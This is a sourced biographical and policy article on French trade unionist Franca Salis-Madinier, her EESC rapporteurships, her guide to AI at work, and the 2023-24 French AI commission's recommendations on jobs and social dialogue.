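# Franca Salis-Madinier: union career, European rapporteurships and the French AI commission

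## Her union post and the bodies on which she has served

Franca Salis-Madinier is a French trade unionist who works on artificial intelligence in the workplace. She has been a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the managers' and professionals' union within the Confédération française démocratique du travail (CFDT), one of France's main union confederations. Until 2025 she also sat on the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society organisations, where she drafted opinions on AI and whistleblower protection. In 2022 she published a book on AI at work, and in September 2023 French Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne named her to a new government committee on generative AI.

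Matignon, the prime minister's office, announced that committee in the press release *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023), which lists fifteen names. They include Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Cédric O, a former junior minister for digital affairs. Salis-Madinier is the only union official among them, which is probably one reason her name comes up when people ask what French unions think about AI. None of her posts gave her the power to make rules. She could argue and bargain as a union secretary, and give advice as a member of the EESC and the government's committee.

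### The CFDT and its cadres

The CFDT descends from the Confédération française des travailleurs chrétiens (CFTC), founded in 1919 on the social doctrine of the Church, according to *History of the CFDT* by CFDT-MAE, a CFDT branch. In 1964 a congress majority dropped the Christian reference and took the present name. A minority kept the old name, so the CFTC still exists as a separate, smaller confederation.

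A French union confederation needs at least 8% of the national vote in workplace elections, among other conditions, to negotiate agreements that cover employees across industries. The labour ministry adds up these votes over a four-year cycle. In the Ministère du Travail's *Résultats du calcul de l'audience syndicale 2025* (2025), the CFDT came first with 26.64%, ahead of the CGT with 22.17%, and three other confederations also passed 8%. Only 36.63% of the 14.3 million registered employees voted, so the CFDT's share amounts to about 1.3 million votes. These figures cover the private sector, but the CFDT (2025) says it also leads when public-sector votes are added.

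In its profile with the CNCDH, France's national human rights commission, the CFDT stresses its independence from the state, political parties and churches. It also wants to use that independence to prompt or change government decisions, and a seat on a prime minister's committee is broadly consistent with that outlook.

A cadre is an employee in the French category for managers, engineers and other senior professionals, which has no neat English equivalent. The category includes plant directors as well as software engineers who manage nobody. In companies with enough cadres, they elect their staff representatives in a separate electoral college, so every union confederation has a reason to seek their votes.

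The CFE-CGC organises cadres and supervisors separately from other employees. Béthoux, Desage and colleagues studied the confederation in *La « drôle de crise » de la CFE-CGC*, combining data on participants in its 2010 congress with observation and interviews. They traced part of its trouble to the difficulty of building a single voice for people whose situations differ so much. In the CFDT, by contrast, cadres belong to the same confederation as other employees, and CFDT Cadres brings them together across industries.

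INSEE's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), an extract from the national business register, gives CFDT Cadres the legal category of a trade union in its own right. CFDT documents call it the UCC, after its formal name, the confederal union of engineers and cadres. The CFDT's *Rapport du traitement des amendements* (2026), prepared for that year's congress in Bordeaux, lists the UCC alongside the industry federations and the pensioners' union. No member union tabled amendments under the UCC's heading, compared with 36 on one resolution under the heading of Interco, the federation that covers local government. This is presumably because ordinary unions belong to the federations, and the UCC spans them.

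CFDT Cadres has a place in the confederation's top leadership. At the 2022 congress, it put forward Laurent Mahieu, then its general secretary, for the confederation's national bureau, in a category separate from those for the regions and the outgoing leadership. He won 94.71% of the vote, according to Syndicalisme Hebdo (2022), the CFDT's magazine.

Salis-Madinier was a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, which has more than one at a time. The CFDT as a whole also has national secretaries, and a member of its own executive is in charge of both digital questions and policy towards cadres, according to the CFDT's *La nouvelle commission exécutive* (2023). So she could speak for the CFDT's cadres on AI, but she did not set the whole confederation's position.

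In September 2023 her portfolio covered Europe, digital affairs, AI and the protection of whistleblowers. These subjects are related. Much of the law on AI and whistleblowing comes from the EU, and cadres are often the employees best placed to notice problems in the accounts or code.

### The European Economic and Social Committee

The EESC gives organised interests a formal hearing in EU lawmaking. Its members sit in three groups: employers in Group I, trade unionists in Group II (the Workers' Group), and representatives of consumers, farmers, charities and other parts of civil society in Group III. Members are also divided into sections by subject. Salis-Madinier belonged to the sections for employment, social affairs and citizenship (SOC) and for the single market, production and consumption (INT).

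Each government draws up a list of candidates for the EESC from employers' organisations, unions and other associations. The European Commission gives its view, and the Council of the EU, where the governments meet, appoints the members for five years. The recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1911* (2025) set out these steps for the current term. In practice, a union needs its own government to put its candidate on the list. The EU treaty forbids members to take binding instructions and requires them to act independently, in the EU's general interest. A CFDT official's drafts at the EESC are therefore not CFDT policy, though she will probably keep her union's views in mind.

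LPSK's *The inaugural plenary session of the European Economic and Social Committee started* (2025), an account by a Lithuanian union confederation, explains that the Committee issues opinions on draft EU laws when the Council, the Parliament or the Commission asks, and on its own initiative when it wants to draw their attention to something. The treaty requires the institutions to consult the Committee on some subjects, but never to follow its opinion. They may set a deadline as short as one month and proceed without the opinion if it has not arrived by then. An EESC opinion's influence therefore depends on its arguments and the majority behind it. A text on AI at work that both employers and unions have voted for is harder for a legislator to dismiss than one that only the unions wanted.

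The rapporteur has to build that majority. A section starts the work by naming a rapporteur and usually setting up a small study group with members from all three groups. Sometimes a second member, often from another group, shares the job as co-rapporteur. The rapporteur writes a first draft, with an expert's help if she wants it, and takes it to the study group. Members object, ask for cuts and propose wording. The rapporteur decides what she can concede without losing the point of the text, and rewrites it. The section then debates amendments and votes.

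If the section adopts the draft, it goes to the full Committee, which meets in plenary nine times a year, according to the EESC. There the rapporteur presents the text and responds to further amendments before a final vote, which requires a simple majority. Opponents can table a counter-opinion, a complete alternative to the rapporteur's text. If the counter-opinion fails but wins at least a quarter of the votes cast, the Committee appends it to the adopted opinion so that readers in the Commission or the Parliament can see how much members disagreed. The Committee also appends defeated amendments that reach the same threshold.

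The rapporteur chooses the starting point, the structure and much of the language, but the final text is the Committee's and includes other people's compromises. A sentence from an opinion that Salis-Madinier steered is therefore stronger evidence of what she was prepared to defend in a vote than of what she would have written alone.

In French, the EESC (Comité économique et social européen) can be confused with the Conseil économique, social et environnemental, a national assembly in Paris that advises the French government and parliament, because both are abbreviated CESE. The CFDT has members on both. Patricia Blancard, another national secretary of CFDT Cadres, sat on the French council in the two terms from 2015 to 2026, according to CESE's *Patricia Blancard*. A CFDT national secretary also chaired the French council's temporary commission on artificial intelligence, according to another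 member's page from the CESE. That commission was separate from both Salis-Madinier's EESC section and the committee that the prime minister set up in 2023.

### Her posts, with dates

No dated source establishes when she joined the CFDT, when CFDT Cadres elected her national secretary, or when she became a member of the EESC and took up her offices there. WAPES's *Social Justice in the Digital Era* (2025), a conference report by the world association of public employment services, lists her EESC offices at the start of 2025. The official EU directory, the Publications Office of the European Union's *EU Whoiswho* (2025), confirms them. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision appointing members of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2025) and the June 2026 edition of *EU Whoiswho* cover the period that followed.

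| Date | Post or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | National secretary of CFDT Cadres; joins the government's committee on generative AI | Matignon |
| 3 February 2025 | Speaks at an EESC conference as vice-president of the SOC section and of the Workers' Group, and as rapporteur on "pro-worker AI" | WAPES |
| 13 May 2025 | Still holds both vice-presidencies and the union post | Publications Office of the European Union |
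| 20 September 2025 | The EESC's 2020–2025 term ends | Council of the European Union |
| 29 September 2025 | New French members' term begins, without her | Council of the European Union |
| 8 June 2026 | Absent from the directory's list of the Workers' Group | Publications Office of the European Union |

In May 2025 she was one of ten vice-presidents of the Workers' Group and one of three vice-presidents of the SOC section. The other two in SOC came from a Bulgarian employers' association and the Church of Sweden, and the section's president was an Italian trade unionist. SOC handles much of the Committee's work on employment, so her office there put her close to the files on AI and jobs.

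Her union portfolio is slightly different in the 2025 directory, which lists Europe and international affairs, digital affairs and AI, but not whistleblowers. Her duties may have changed, or the entry may just be shorter. No dated source after May 2025 shows whether she still holds the union post.

She was not, however, reappointed to the EESC. France missed the 10 June 2025 cut-off for the Council's first batch of appointments, so its members are in a second decision, Decision 2025/2044, which the Council of the European Union (2025) published on 9 October. It names 24 French members. The CFDT's two seats went to Christophe Béguinet, who handles relations with higher education at the electricity network operator Enedis, and Aurélie Seigne, head of the confederation's economy and society department. The June 2026 directory lists both for the CFDT. Salis-Madinier's seat therefore lapsed on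 20 September 2025 at the latest. A month after that date, the new Committee chose the Irish farmer Séamus Boland as its president at a plenary reported in BTA's *European Economic and Social Committee Holds 600th Plenary Session* (2025). The Council's decision gives no reason for the change, and a union can rotate its seats for ordinary reasons.

### Social dialogue and algorithmic management

Much of what a union official can do about AI at work is through social dialogue, which covers information, consultation and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives, sometimes with government. The three give workers very different degrees of influence. Suppose a French insurer with 300 employees wants a program that drafts replies to customers' claims. The law requires it to consult the elected staff committee before it brings in new technology, and the committee may call in an expert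 to examine the tool. The committee then gives an opinion, but management can go ahead even if the opinion is negative. If the unions want a promise that bonuses won't depend on how many drafts employees accept, they have to negotiate an agreement and get the employer to sign it.

According to WAPES, speakers at the February 2025 conference called for the technology industry to join discussions between unions, employers and governments. The idea has some merit, because an employer who has bought a system off the shelf often cannot explain how it works.

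Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. In a warehouse, for example, a handheld scanner directs a picker to the next shelf, times the walk, compares the day's average with a target and sends a warning when the average drops. A supervisor may never have looked at the case. This requires only a timer and a fixed threshold, not advanced AI, so a union that objected only to "AI" would miss it.

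The same conference discussed software that filters job applications and may discriminate by ethnicity, disability or gender. This falls just outside the definition, since applicants are not yet workers, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists recruitment and the management of workers under the same heading of high-risk uses. Cadres can encounter these systems in several roles. One may have chosen the warehouse software, another may have written it, and a third may have to deliver its warnings while a dashboard measures how quickly she does so.

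## Her guide and her teaching on AI at work

Salis-Madinier's longest work on the subject is a legal handbook, *Le guide de l'intelligence artificielle au travail*, which the French publisher Eyrolles released on 6 January 2022. It has 224 pages and a preface by Cécile Dejoux, a professor at the Cnam, a public institution for adult higher education in Paris. Salis-Madinier wrote it for employees who work alongside AI, often without realising it, and for the staff representatives and managers who have to deal with its arrival.

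The EESC published her condensed English version, *A guide to Artificial Intelligence at the workplace*, dated 2021. It is a report under her name, not an opinion the Committee voted on. Some passages state her union's policy, for example that CFDT Cadres wants EU rules to require people's informed consent before anyone uses their data. Laurent Berger, who then led the CFDT, argues in an afterword that human resources directors must be able to overrule an algorithm.

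### What the guide offers an employee

Employees often don't know they are dealing with AI, because it can be added to software the company already uses. So the first of eight questions Salis Madinier suggests asking management is whether the organisation uses AI systems. Others cover who decided to buy the system and why, whether employees helped to design it, whom it could harm and who owns the data. A staff representative could ask all of these without technical training.

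The situations she covers include hiring, where some recruiters use video-interview software that marks candidates on their vocabulary, voice and facial expressions. She argues that these marks have no scientific basis and that the law should regulate their use. She also covers surveillance of people working from home. Her union heard of a French call centre where supervisors could watch telemarketers' screens live at any time. She points readers to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which considers permanent screen-sharing and recording every keystroke disproportionate.

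A third situation is a promotion decided by an algorithm. Suppose a program ranks six engineers for a senior post and places one woman last. In an interview in the guide, Abel Gouttenoire, a legal researcher at the CFDT, explains what the engineer can do under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. She can ask for her data, the ranking and its criteria without giving a reason. The employer has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. If the automated decision affects her significantly, she can also ask for a human to intervene. If the employer refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority, and the company risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

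These rights have limits. The employer can withhold material that would expose a colleague's correspondence or a business secret. Gouttenoire also said that the right of access had not yet led to litigation of this kind, so in 2021 the guide's most useful tool for individuals was largely untested. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies only to decisions made by a machine alone, so if a manager signs off the ranking, even after barely looking at it, the employer can argue that the rule doesn't apply.

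The guide's collective tools give unions more options. A 2002 EU directive entitles workers' representatives in larger workplaces to be informed and consulted about major changes in how work is organised. The GDPR allows unions and employers to agree more specific rules on employees' data. In France, a representative union can bring a group action when the same data breach has harmed at least two workers. Salis Madinier also points out that EU whistleblower law can protect an employee who reports a discriminatory algorithm, which connects two subjects in her union portfolio.

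Her interview with Vincent Gimeno, a CFDT shop steward at the telecoms company Orange, suggests that these legal options can fall short in practice. He says management never consulted staff representatives about AI, despite repeated requests. The CFDT had already signed an agreement on digital transformation there, with a national committee to examine new projects, but the committee did not last. Gimeno wanted unions to have a veto over each deployment. This is one side's account, but it shows that a signed agreement may achieve little if nobody keeps it going.

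The English version's facts are not always reliable. It gives both 2015 and 2018 as the year in which Amazon dropped a recruitment tool that favoured men, and it credits Google with a model of 175 billion parameters, which is the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. It describes the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. Salis Madinier thought the final law might not appear until 2025, but the EU adopted it in May 2024. She also complained that the draft barely mentioned workers or their representatives, an objection she pursued at the EESC.

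### Benefits, harms and the last word

On 21 May 2024, the day of the AI Act's final adoption, Salis-Madinier gave two talks at a seminar on employment policy run by the French labour and finance ministries. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) published the slides in *Intelligence artificielle et emploi* (2024) and also issued a written summary of the day.

Her first talk dealt with the content and conditions of work. She expected most jobs to change, for both cadres and other employees. The benefits she listed included fewer long and tedious tasks, more interesting work, greater autonomy and faster learning for new recruits. The harms included closer surveillance, loss of control over the pace of work, weaker relations between colleagues and skills that go out of date sooner. She also warned that people could become exhausted when software takes all the easy cases and leaves them only the difficult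 ones. For example, an adviser who used to recover between angry callers by doing a simple address change no longer gets that break.

She said that generative AI could do the work of a junior consultant and make senior ones more productive. That is good for the seniors, but doing that work is part of how juniors become senior. Gimeno had raised the same problem at Orange, asking how the company would train new advisers once AI handled the simple requests.

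Her French examples were mostly about algorithmic management. At La Poste, the postal operator, a tool called PopIA had begun to organise working time and team schedules. Chronopost, a parcel company, tracked individual delivery workers by Net Promoter Score, a measure of how likely customers say they are to recommend a service. A customer may mark down the courier for a parcel that left the depot late. She also warned that office software generates enough data for employers to build behavioural profiles of their staff and use them in appraisals. The slides give no results from any of these cases, so they show little about how the tools affected workers.

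Another speaker's evidence gave her concern some support. Angelica Salvi Del Pero of the OECD presented a survey in which workers generally reported that AI had improved their performance and job satisfaction, but those managed by AI reported smaller benefits than those who worked with it. These are workers' own assessments, and people under algorithmic management may have had worse jobs to begin with. Still, the difference suggests that a union should treat a scheduling system and a writing assistant as separate problems.

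Salis-Madinier's basic rule was that humans must stay in command. She said designers of high-risk systems should let a person control how the system operates and have the final say on its decisions. This only helps if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree. A manager who must approve 200 automated warnings before lunch, for example, doesn't have time to review each one properly.

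### The job-loss forecasts

The seminar slides include a chart of forecasts from five institutions, under a title that calls AI's effect on job losses "the great uncertainty". The chart comes just before the title slide of her first talk, but it may not be hers, because DG Trésor's summary reports the same range of forecasts in the opening remarks of Jean-Emmanuel Ray, a law professor who co-chaired the seminar.

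| Institution | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 12% | Not defined on the slide |
| McKinsey | 14% | Not defined on the slide |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 30% | Jobs in advanced economies where AI could perform key tasks now done by people |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | 5.5% | Jobs in high-income countries that generative AI could potentially automate |
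| French AI commission | 5.5% | Jobs AI could replace, before counting new ones |

The summary describes the forecasts as gross job losses, which leave out any jobs AI creates. This description is too strong for the ILO and IMF figures, which measure how many jobs AI could affect in a particular way and don't predict how many employers will cut. The two institutions also disagree less sharply than the chart suggests, because the ILO looked only at generative AI and used a narrower test. The ILO study, a 2023 working paper by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, is in DG Trésor's bibliography for the seminar. The bibliography lists nothing from Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, so it is better not to comment on their two figures.

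A month before the seminar, Besson, Dozias and colleagues (2024), in *Les enjeux économiques de l'intelligence artificielle*, called attempts to measure AI's economic effects still exploratory. A more recent DG Trésor paper explains one reason. Automating tasks reduces the demand for labour, but it can also lower a company's costs and raise demand for its products, which may lead it to hire. The net effect depends on which force is stronger, and this can't be determined by counting exposed jobs.

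At a round table in the 2025–26 session, French legislators were still asking whether anyone could forecast AI's effect on employment (Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*). The ILO and IMF estimates reflect what AI could do around 2023. Systems in 2026 can complete much longer tasks on their own, so neither 5.5% nor 30% is a sound forecast for today.

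### What she wants unions to bargain over

In her second talk, Salis-Madinier discussed collective bargaining. She quoted a 2021 report by a commission led by the economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole. The commission argued that where workers' representatives have a say, managers must win their support before deploying major technologies, and that this can counteract incentives to automate too much. French staff committees, whose opinions don't bind management, have no such power.

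Her slides list six subjects for those negotiations. Jobs and training come first, followed by working conditions, which include surveillance, the pace of work, mental health, discrimination and autonomy. Next is algorithmic management, which covers who takes a decision and whether the employer can explain it. She lists data protection separately from the quality of the data and algorithms. The separation makes sense because a company can store its personnel records securely and still train a promotion tool on twenty years of biased decisions.

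The last subject is how productivity gains are shared. According to DG Trésor, she suggested that workers might receive their share through shorter hours or a division of the value created. If a claims team can process five days' worth of files in four, the employer can cut a fifth of the posts, raise the target or give everyone Friday off. Software doesn't determine which of these happens, so a share of the gains is perhaps the most traditional union demand on her list.

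She wanted company agreements to include clauses on AI and to require employers to give details of the systems they use and the data they collect. She also wanted representatives to help choose the tools and employees to test them before a full launch. The other speakers broadly agreed that social dialogue mattered. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor, thought French labour law already had suitable instruments, including an underused process for planning future skills. But he wanted employers to pay for expert assessments of AI systems and called for a national agreement across industries. Gilbert Cette, the economist who closed the seminar, preferred bargaining partly because he feared heavier regulation in Europe.

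Salvi Del Pero added that workers generally fare better with AI when employers consult their representatives. This is consistent with Salis-Madinier's argument, though employers who consult may also be better employers in other ways.

### Her model agreements

Her most detailed foreign example is a 2016 agreement between the German rail union EVG and the railway company Deutsche Bahn. Its text, in EVG's *Tarifvertrag zur Zukunft der Arbeit im Rahmen der Digitalisierung im DB-Konzern* (2016), applies to digital innovations in general, so the parties don't have to argue about whether a tool counts as AI.

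Deutsche Bahn must involve workers' representatives while it is still planning or developing a system, and set out the likely effects as far as it can. The two sides then discuss the criteria for judging the system and agree on checks along the way. The criteria cover changes to people's tasks and training, productivity and staffing, the organisation of work, and protection from risks such as electronic monitoring. If the company runs a pilot, it must give the representatives an evaluation before the wider launch. The parties use a final assessment of the effects to decide whether they need further rules.

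Salis-Madinier described the company's duty as carrying out periodic assessments. The text instead ties assessments to stages of a project, which leaves less protection against a system that changes after its launch. It also gives representatives no general veto. It does include a budget for keeping workers employable, under a heading that refers to productivity gains, so it touches on the hardest item on her bargaining list.

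The parties continued the agreement in a new version, EVG's *Tarifvertrag zur Zukunft der Arbeit im Rahmen der Digitalisierung im DB-Konzern* (2018). The best outside evidence on what followed is Harbecke and Mühge's *Digitalisierungsstrategien im Portrait* (2020), a set of case studies based on documents and interviews with works council members, their advisers and union officials. They found that existing agreements at Deutsche Bahn were an important basis for a broader one, which the group works council and management signed in March 2018 after two years of negotiation. In it, the company committed to sharing productivity gains with employees, and each workplace would decide how.

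One concrete result was a programme to give digital devices to about 60,000 employees who had none, including cleaners and bus drivers. Management hesitated at first, but the rollout was under way by the time of the study. The works council warned staff in its newsletter that the 2018 text contained hardly any enforceable claims. Harbecke and Mühge offer good evidence that bargaining continued and produced some results. However, they relied on interviews with the workers' side and did not check whether Deutsche Bahn delivered the evaluations that the 2016 agreement requires when the company pilots a system.

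Her other examples are much less detailed. In 2022 the clothing retailer H&M and the German services union ver.di reached an agreement covering 14,300 employees. According to DG Trésor, H&M must have a joint digitalisation council with the union, protect staff against dismissal, maintain their skills and allow trials of new technology. The British union Community obtained a plan from the insurer Zurich to train workers for new jobs as it automates, with the aim of keeping all its staff. In Spain, the insurer AXA agreed with unions to be transparent when it introduces AI tools.

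The slides contain no evidence that H&M, Zurich or AXA carried out these terms. Some of the promises would be easier for a union to enforce than others. A union can easily tell whether a council has met, but an employer can miss an "aim" of keeping all its staff without breaking its promise. The slide doesn't specify what AXA's duty requires, which could be anything from a line in a newsletter to a full account of how a tool ranks employees.

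France has produced little to match the German example. In *Le développement du dialogue social technologique en France* (2025), Anact, the national agency for working conditions, reported that employers do not always inform or consult staff committees about digital changes, and systematically negotiate over them even less often. The national agreement that Loiseau wanted did not exist. The CFDT's *Tableau de bord des leviers réglementaires et des outils juridiques à mobiliser*, a later guide for its private-sector activists, similarly says that these systems are discussed too rarely in workplaces, although many legal tools are available. In his preface to the Anact report, Cyril Cosme, who heads the ILO's office in France, suggests that this is because French bargaining still centres on pay, hours and social protection, and many employers regard the organisation of work as theirs to decide.

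## The French AI commission of 2023 and 2024

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne promised the committee at a gathering of business leaders on 28 August 2023 and installed it on 19 September. Its members had six months to propose changes to France's national AI strategy, which dated from 2018. A press release from the prime minister's office called the group the first committee on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By March 2024 it had become the Commission de l'intelligence artificielle. Neither the press release nor the commission's report explains the change, but the wider name fits better because the commission's main evidence on jobs came from older kinds of AI.

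### Members and method

The committee had 15 members, including its co-chairs, Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. Aghion is an economist who studies innovation, and Bouverot chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading university-level school in Paris.

Several members came from business. Joëlle Barral was a scientific director at Google, Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch had founded Mistral. Bernard Charlès ran Dassault Systèmes, which makes industrial design software, and Nozha Boujemaa handled digital trust at the sports retailer Decathlon. Isabelle Ryl, who directed an AI institute in Paris, and the computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux came from research. The other members included Alexandra Bensamoun, a law professor; Luc Julia, a generative AI specialist; Gilles Babinet, who chaired the national digital council; Martin Tisné, co-founder of a partnership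 for open government; and Cédric O, who had left government and become a consultant.

Salis-Madinier was the only trade union officer on the list. It included nobody from an employers' federation, although several members ran or advised businesses.

According to the commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), members served in a personal capacity, for their expertise. Salis-Madinier therefore did not formally represent the CFDT. Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the members, who held 23 plenary sessions. The commission heard from about 600 experts and interested parties and ran an online consultation that drew 6,917 responses. Most participants did not fear losing their jobs to AI, but many wanted training and, after that, social dialogue. The commission acknowledged that the respondents were not fully representative of the population, partly because more men than women replied.

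The members gave the report their "general approval", and its recommendations represent what the commission called a majority consensus. Salis-Madinier's membership is therefore weak evidence that she agreed with any particular sentence. The chapters on work don't credit passages to individual members. Some passages resemble what she taught at her seminar in May 2024, such as the warning that people may become exhausted if software leaves them only complex tasks. But the seminar came two months after the report, so she may have been drawing on it.

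### What the commission recommended on work

The commission wanted social dialogue to be the "cornerstone" of AI use. It found that workers and their representatives had little say in the choice of technology, and that employers made little use of the existing procedures for informing and consulting them. One reason was that employers presented AI as a technical matter, and another was that IT and human resources departments often worked separately.

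The commission proposed training representatives and involving them repeatedly as a project develops. Their opinion on the first version of a scheduling tool, for example, is of limited use if the employer changes the tool's settings three times in the following year. The commission also suggested that unions help build chatbots to explain the labour code and company agreements to employees.

The commission considered existing labour and data protection law sufficient for the moment, provided that the authorities enforced it, and did not propose a veto for staff representatives. As an example of enforcement, it cited the €32 million fine that the CNIL imposed on Amazon for excessively monitoring warehouse workers through their scanners, including interruptions of a few seconds. It also called for a stronger labour inspectorate.

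Four of its 25 recommendations bear most directly on jobs, social dialogue and training.

| No. | Recommendation | Lead ministries | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Study AI's effects on the number and quality of jobs | Labour; civil service | €5 million |
| 3 | Use social dialogue to develop AI's uses and control its risks | Labour | €0 |
| 6 | Bring AI into all higher education courses and introduce it in secondary schools | Higher education; education | €1.2 billion |
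| 7 | Invest in continuing training for the workforce | Labour; civil service | €200 million |

The commission put the cost of the whole plan at €27 billion in its table and about €5 billion a year in its text. Recommendations 2, 3 and 7 together account for less than 1% of that, while the commission wanted €7.7 billion for semiconductors. It also put the cost of social dialogue at zero, which is hard to reconcile with its call for trained representatives unless employers or unions were to pay for the training.

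The amount for continuing training is small even compared with the €500 million that La Poste, one of the commission's own examples, had set aside for digital training over five years. The commission argued that companies have their own reasons to train employees, so the state should concentrate on identifying needs, making the range of courses easier to understand and helping jobseekers. This argument is reasonable for companies that expect to keep their staff, but an employer planning to cut an administrative team has less reason to pay to retrain its members for new careers.

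The commission projected that by 2034 France would need about 56,000 people a year to develop AI and another 25,000 to apply it in fields such as law or health. The national audit office had earlier estimated that there were 16,687 places on specialised AI courses. The commission made its projections by extending recent trends in job vacancies and recruitment for ten years, which is a weak basis for planning in a field that changes this fast.

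### The argument about jobs

The commission estimated that AI could directly replace about 5% of jobs in a country like France (5.5% in the slides from the May 2024 seminar). It reasoned that 19 out of 20 jobs include tasks that AI cannot perform, so automation would change most of them without eliminating them.

It also did its own study, using an annual survey of companies by INSEE, the national statistics office. Among companies that had not adopted AI in 2018, it compared 321 that did so by 2020 with 897 that did not. Employment had followed similar trends in the two groups before adoption, but afterwards it grew more in the companies that had adopted AI, mostly because they created new jobs. But those that used AI for administration or marketing reduced their employment of mid-level administrative and sales staff compared with the others.

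This evidence is useful for understanding AI before ChatGPT. The commission conceded that a company may grow by taking customers from competitors, and that the competitors' job losses would not appear in the company's employment figures. It cited American research that found a positive effect across whole sectors, but that research also covered older AI.

The evidence on generative AI was thinner. In one study, customer service agents who received an AI assistant became more productive and were less likely to quit. The commission took this as a sign of a positive effect on employment, but fewer resignations don't show that employers will still need as many agents. Another study found that freelancers on an American platform lost work and income after the launch of ChatGPT. The commission still concluded that the overall effect on jobs should be positive, though it expected some occupations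 to shrink or disappear.

Luc Mathieu, a national secretary of the CFDT, responded on 13 March 2024 in *Faire des travailleurs les acteurs de transformations numériques justes et responsables*. He wrote that the CFDT had taken part in the commission's work, although under the commission's rules members served in a personal capacity. He welcomed the recommendations on social dialogue, training for all workers, environmental transparency and evaluating algorithms.

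However, Mathieu called the report "excessively optimistic" about jobs and said it offered no answer to workers in occupations exposed to automation. He demanded a form of job-transition insurance for people affected by digital or ecological change, but did not say who would pay for it or what a worker would receive. He also wanted strict controls on access to health data and a discussion of how companies share the gains from AI.

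"No answer" goes a little too far, since the commission did recommend retraining and public support for sectors that lose jobs. But its labour recommendations include no new income protection for someone like an accounts clerk who is looking for another post. The charge of optimism also has some force, given how little the commission could know about generative AI. The statement gives the CFDT's view and doesn't show whether Salis-Madinier had made the same objections inside the commission.

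On 26 March the two co-chairs appeared before members of both houses of parliament, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Aghion said that in the commission's sample, the hiring that came with higher productivity had outweighed the jobs lost to automation. He accepted that mid-level administrative and sales jobs were at risk, and said France would need to adapt its labour market and training.

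Senator Pascale Gruny asked whether low-skilled workers without the means to retrain would be left behind. Aghion replied that Denmark already had an effective system of training and "flexicurity", in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily but the state supports the people dismissed with unemployment benefits and help finding work. This model is closer to the CFDT's insurance than anything in the labour recommendations, though a French union might not welcome the easier dismissals.

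### What followed by late 2026

At the same hearing, the deputy Pierre Henriet asked who would oversee the implementation of the recommendations. Bouverot, who had no arrangement to announce, put the question back to parliament and wondered whether the commission could carry out a review every six months. The commission had asked for a new national strategy by the end of June 2024. According to the national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy's third phase at the Paris summit in February 2025, and details followed over the next few months.

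The available evidence does not show that the government had fully carried out any of the four labour recommendations by late 2026, though ministries may have taken some action, particularly on training. *Osez l'IA*, the government's national plan to encourage the use of AI, presented the technology as a chance to transform jobs and create new ones.

Social dialogue is easier to assess. In December 2024 the CFDT (2024) reported that more company agreements mentioned AI's effects on jobs and skills, but still too few given how widely AI was used. A year later Anact described dialogue on technology as still at an early stage and presented seven projects as inspiration. In *Numérique et intelligence artificielle* (2026), a briefing for its congress that year, the CFDT was still demanding that employers bring AI into social dialogue. As an employer, the state had the same problem, and three government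 inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), proposed that all public administrations strengthen dialogue with staff over technology. So by 2026 there were some examples of what recommendation 3 called for, but it was not yet normal practice.

Research on jobs also continued. LaborIA, a joint project of the labour ministry and the computing institute Inria, was still active, and its scientific director spoke at a parliamentary round table recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'entreprise* (2026). However, LaborIA dates from 2021, so it did not result from the commission's work. The economist Axelle Arquié had founded an observatory of threatened and emerging jobs, but it is unclear whether this was connected to recommendation 2. The Assemblée nationale records that she and Simon Bunel, a former rapporteur of the commission, spoke at the April 2026 round table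 on whether anyone can forecast AI's effect on jobs.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and other organisations, in February 2025. Salis-Madinier took part in several events around it. On 7 February she spoke at a morning of public debate organised by the French economic, social and environmental council and the national digital council (Conseil national du numérique). The transcript is in the digital council's *IA : la voie citoyenne*.

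She said that workers had not always shared in the benefits of earlier industrial revolutions, especially where they were poorly organised. She thought unions could stop employers from using AI to cut jobs or worsen conditions. She also warned that algorithmic management was spreading beyond delivery and ride-hailing platforms. She argued that employees cannot freely consent to an employer's use of their data, because the employer has so much more power. She therefore wanted to extend the transparency rules in the EU's 2024 law on platform work to all workers.

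Speakers from another union, Solidaires Finances Publiques, described a lack of social dialogue at the French tax administration, where they said management had introduced data analysis tools without consulting employees or their representatives. The administration uses data analysis to choose whom to audit. According to the union, the system prompted 52% of company audits in 2022 but accounted for only 13.6% of the sums claimed. The administration linked it to a reduction of 500 posts, about a quarter of the staff who select cases for audit. This is one side's account, given less than a year after the commission had asked public administrations to build AI tools with their staff.

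On 10 February, Salis-Madinier moderated a summit workshop on AI and workers that included union leaders, chief executives and government representatives. The same day, as rapporteur of the EESC's January opinion on AI at work, she introduced a side event that the EESC held with the French council. According to the EESC, she said that AI's effect on jobs was not predetermined: "We want machines to complement and empower humans, not replace them."

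The summit's organisers asked the CGT, France's second-largest union confederation in the private sector, for a written contribution. In it, the CGT complained that they had not formally invited French, European or international unions to help shape the event, particularly its strand on the future of work. The only exception it mentioned was an existing French committee for social dialogue on European and international affairs. Salis-Madinier moderated a workshop, but this does not contradict the complaint, because moderating is different from helping to decide what the summit should be about.

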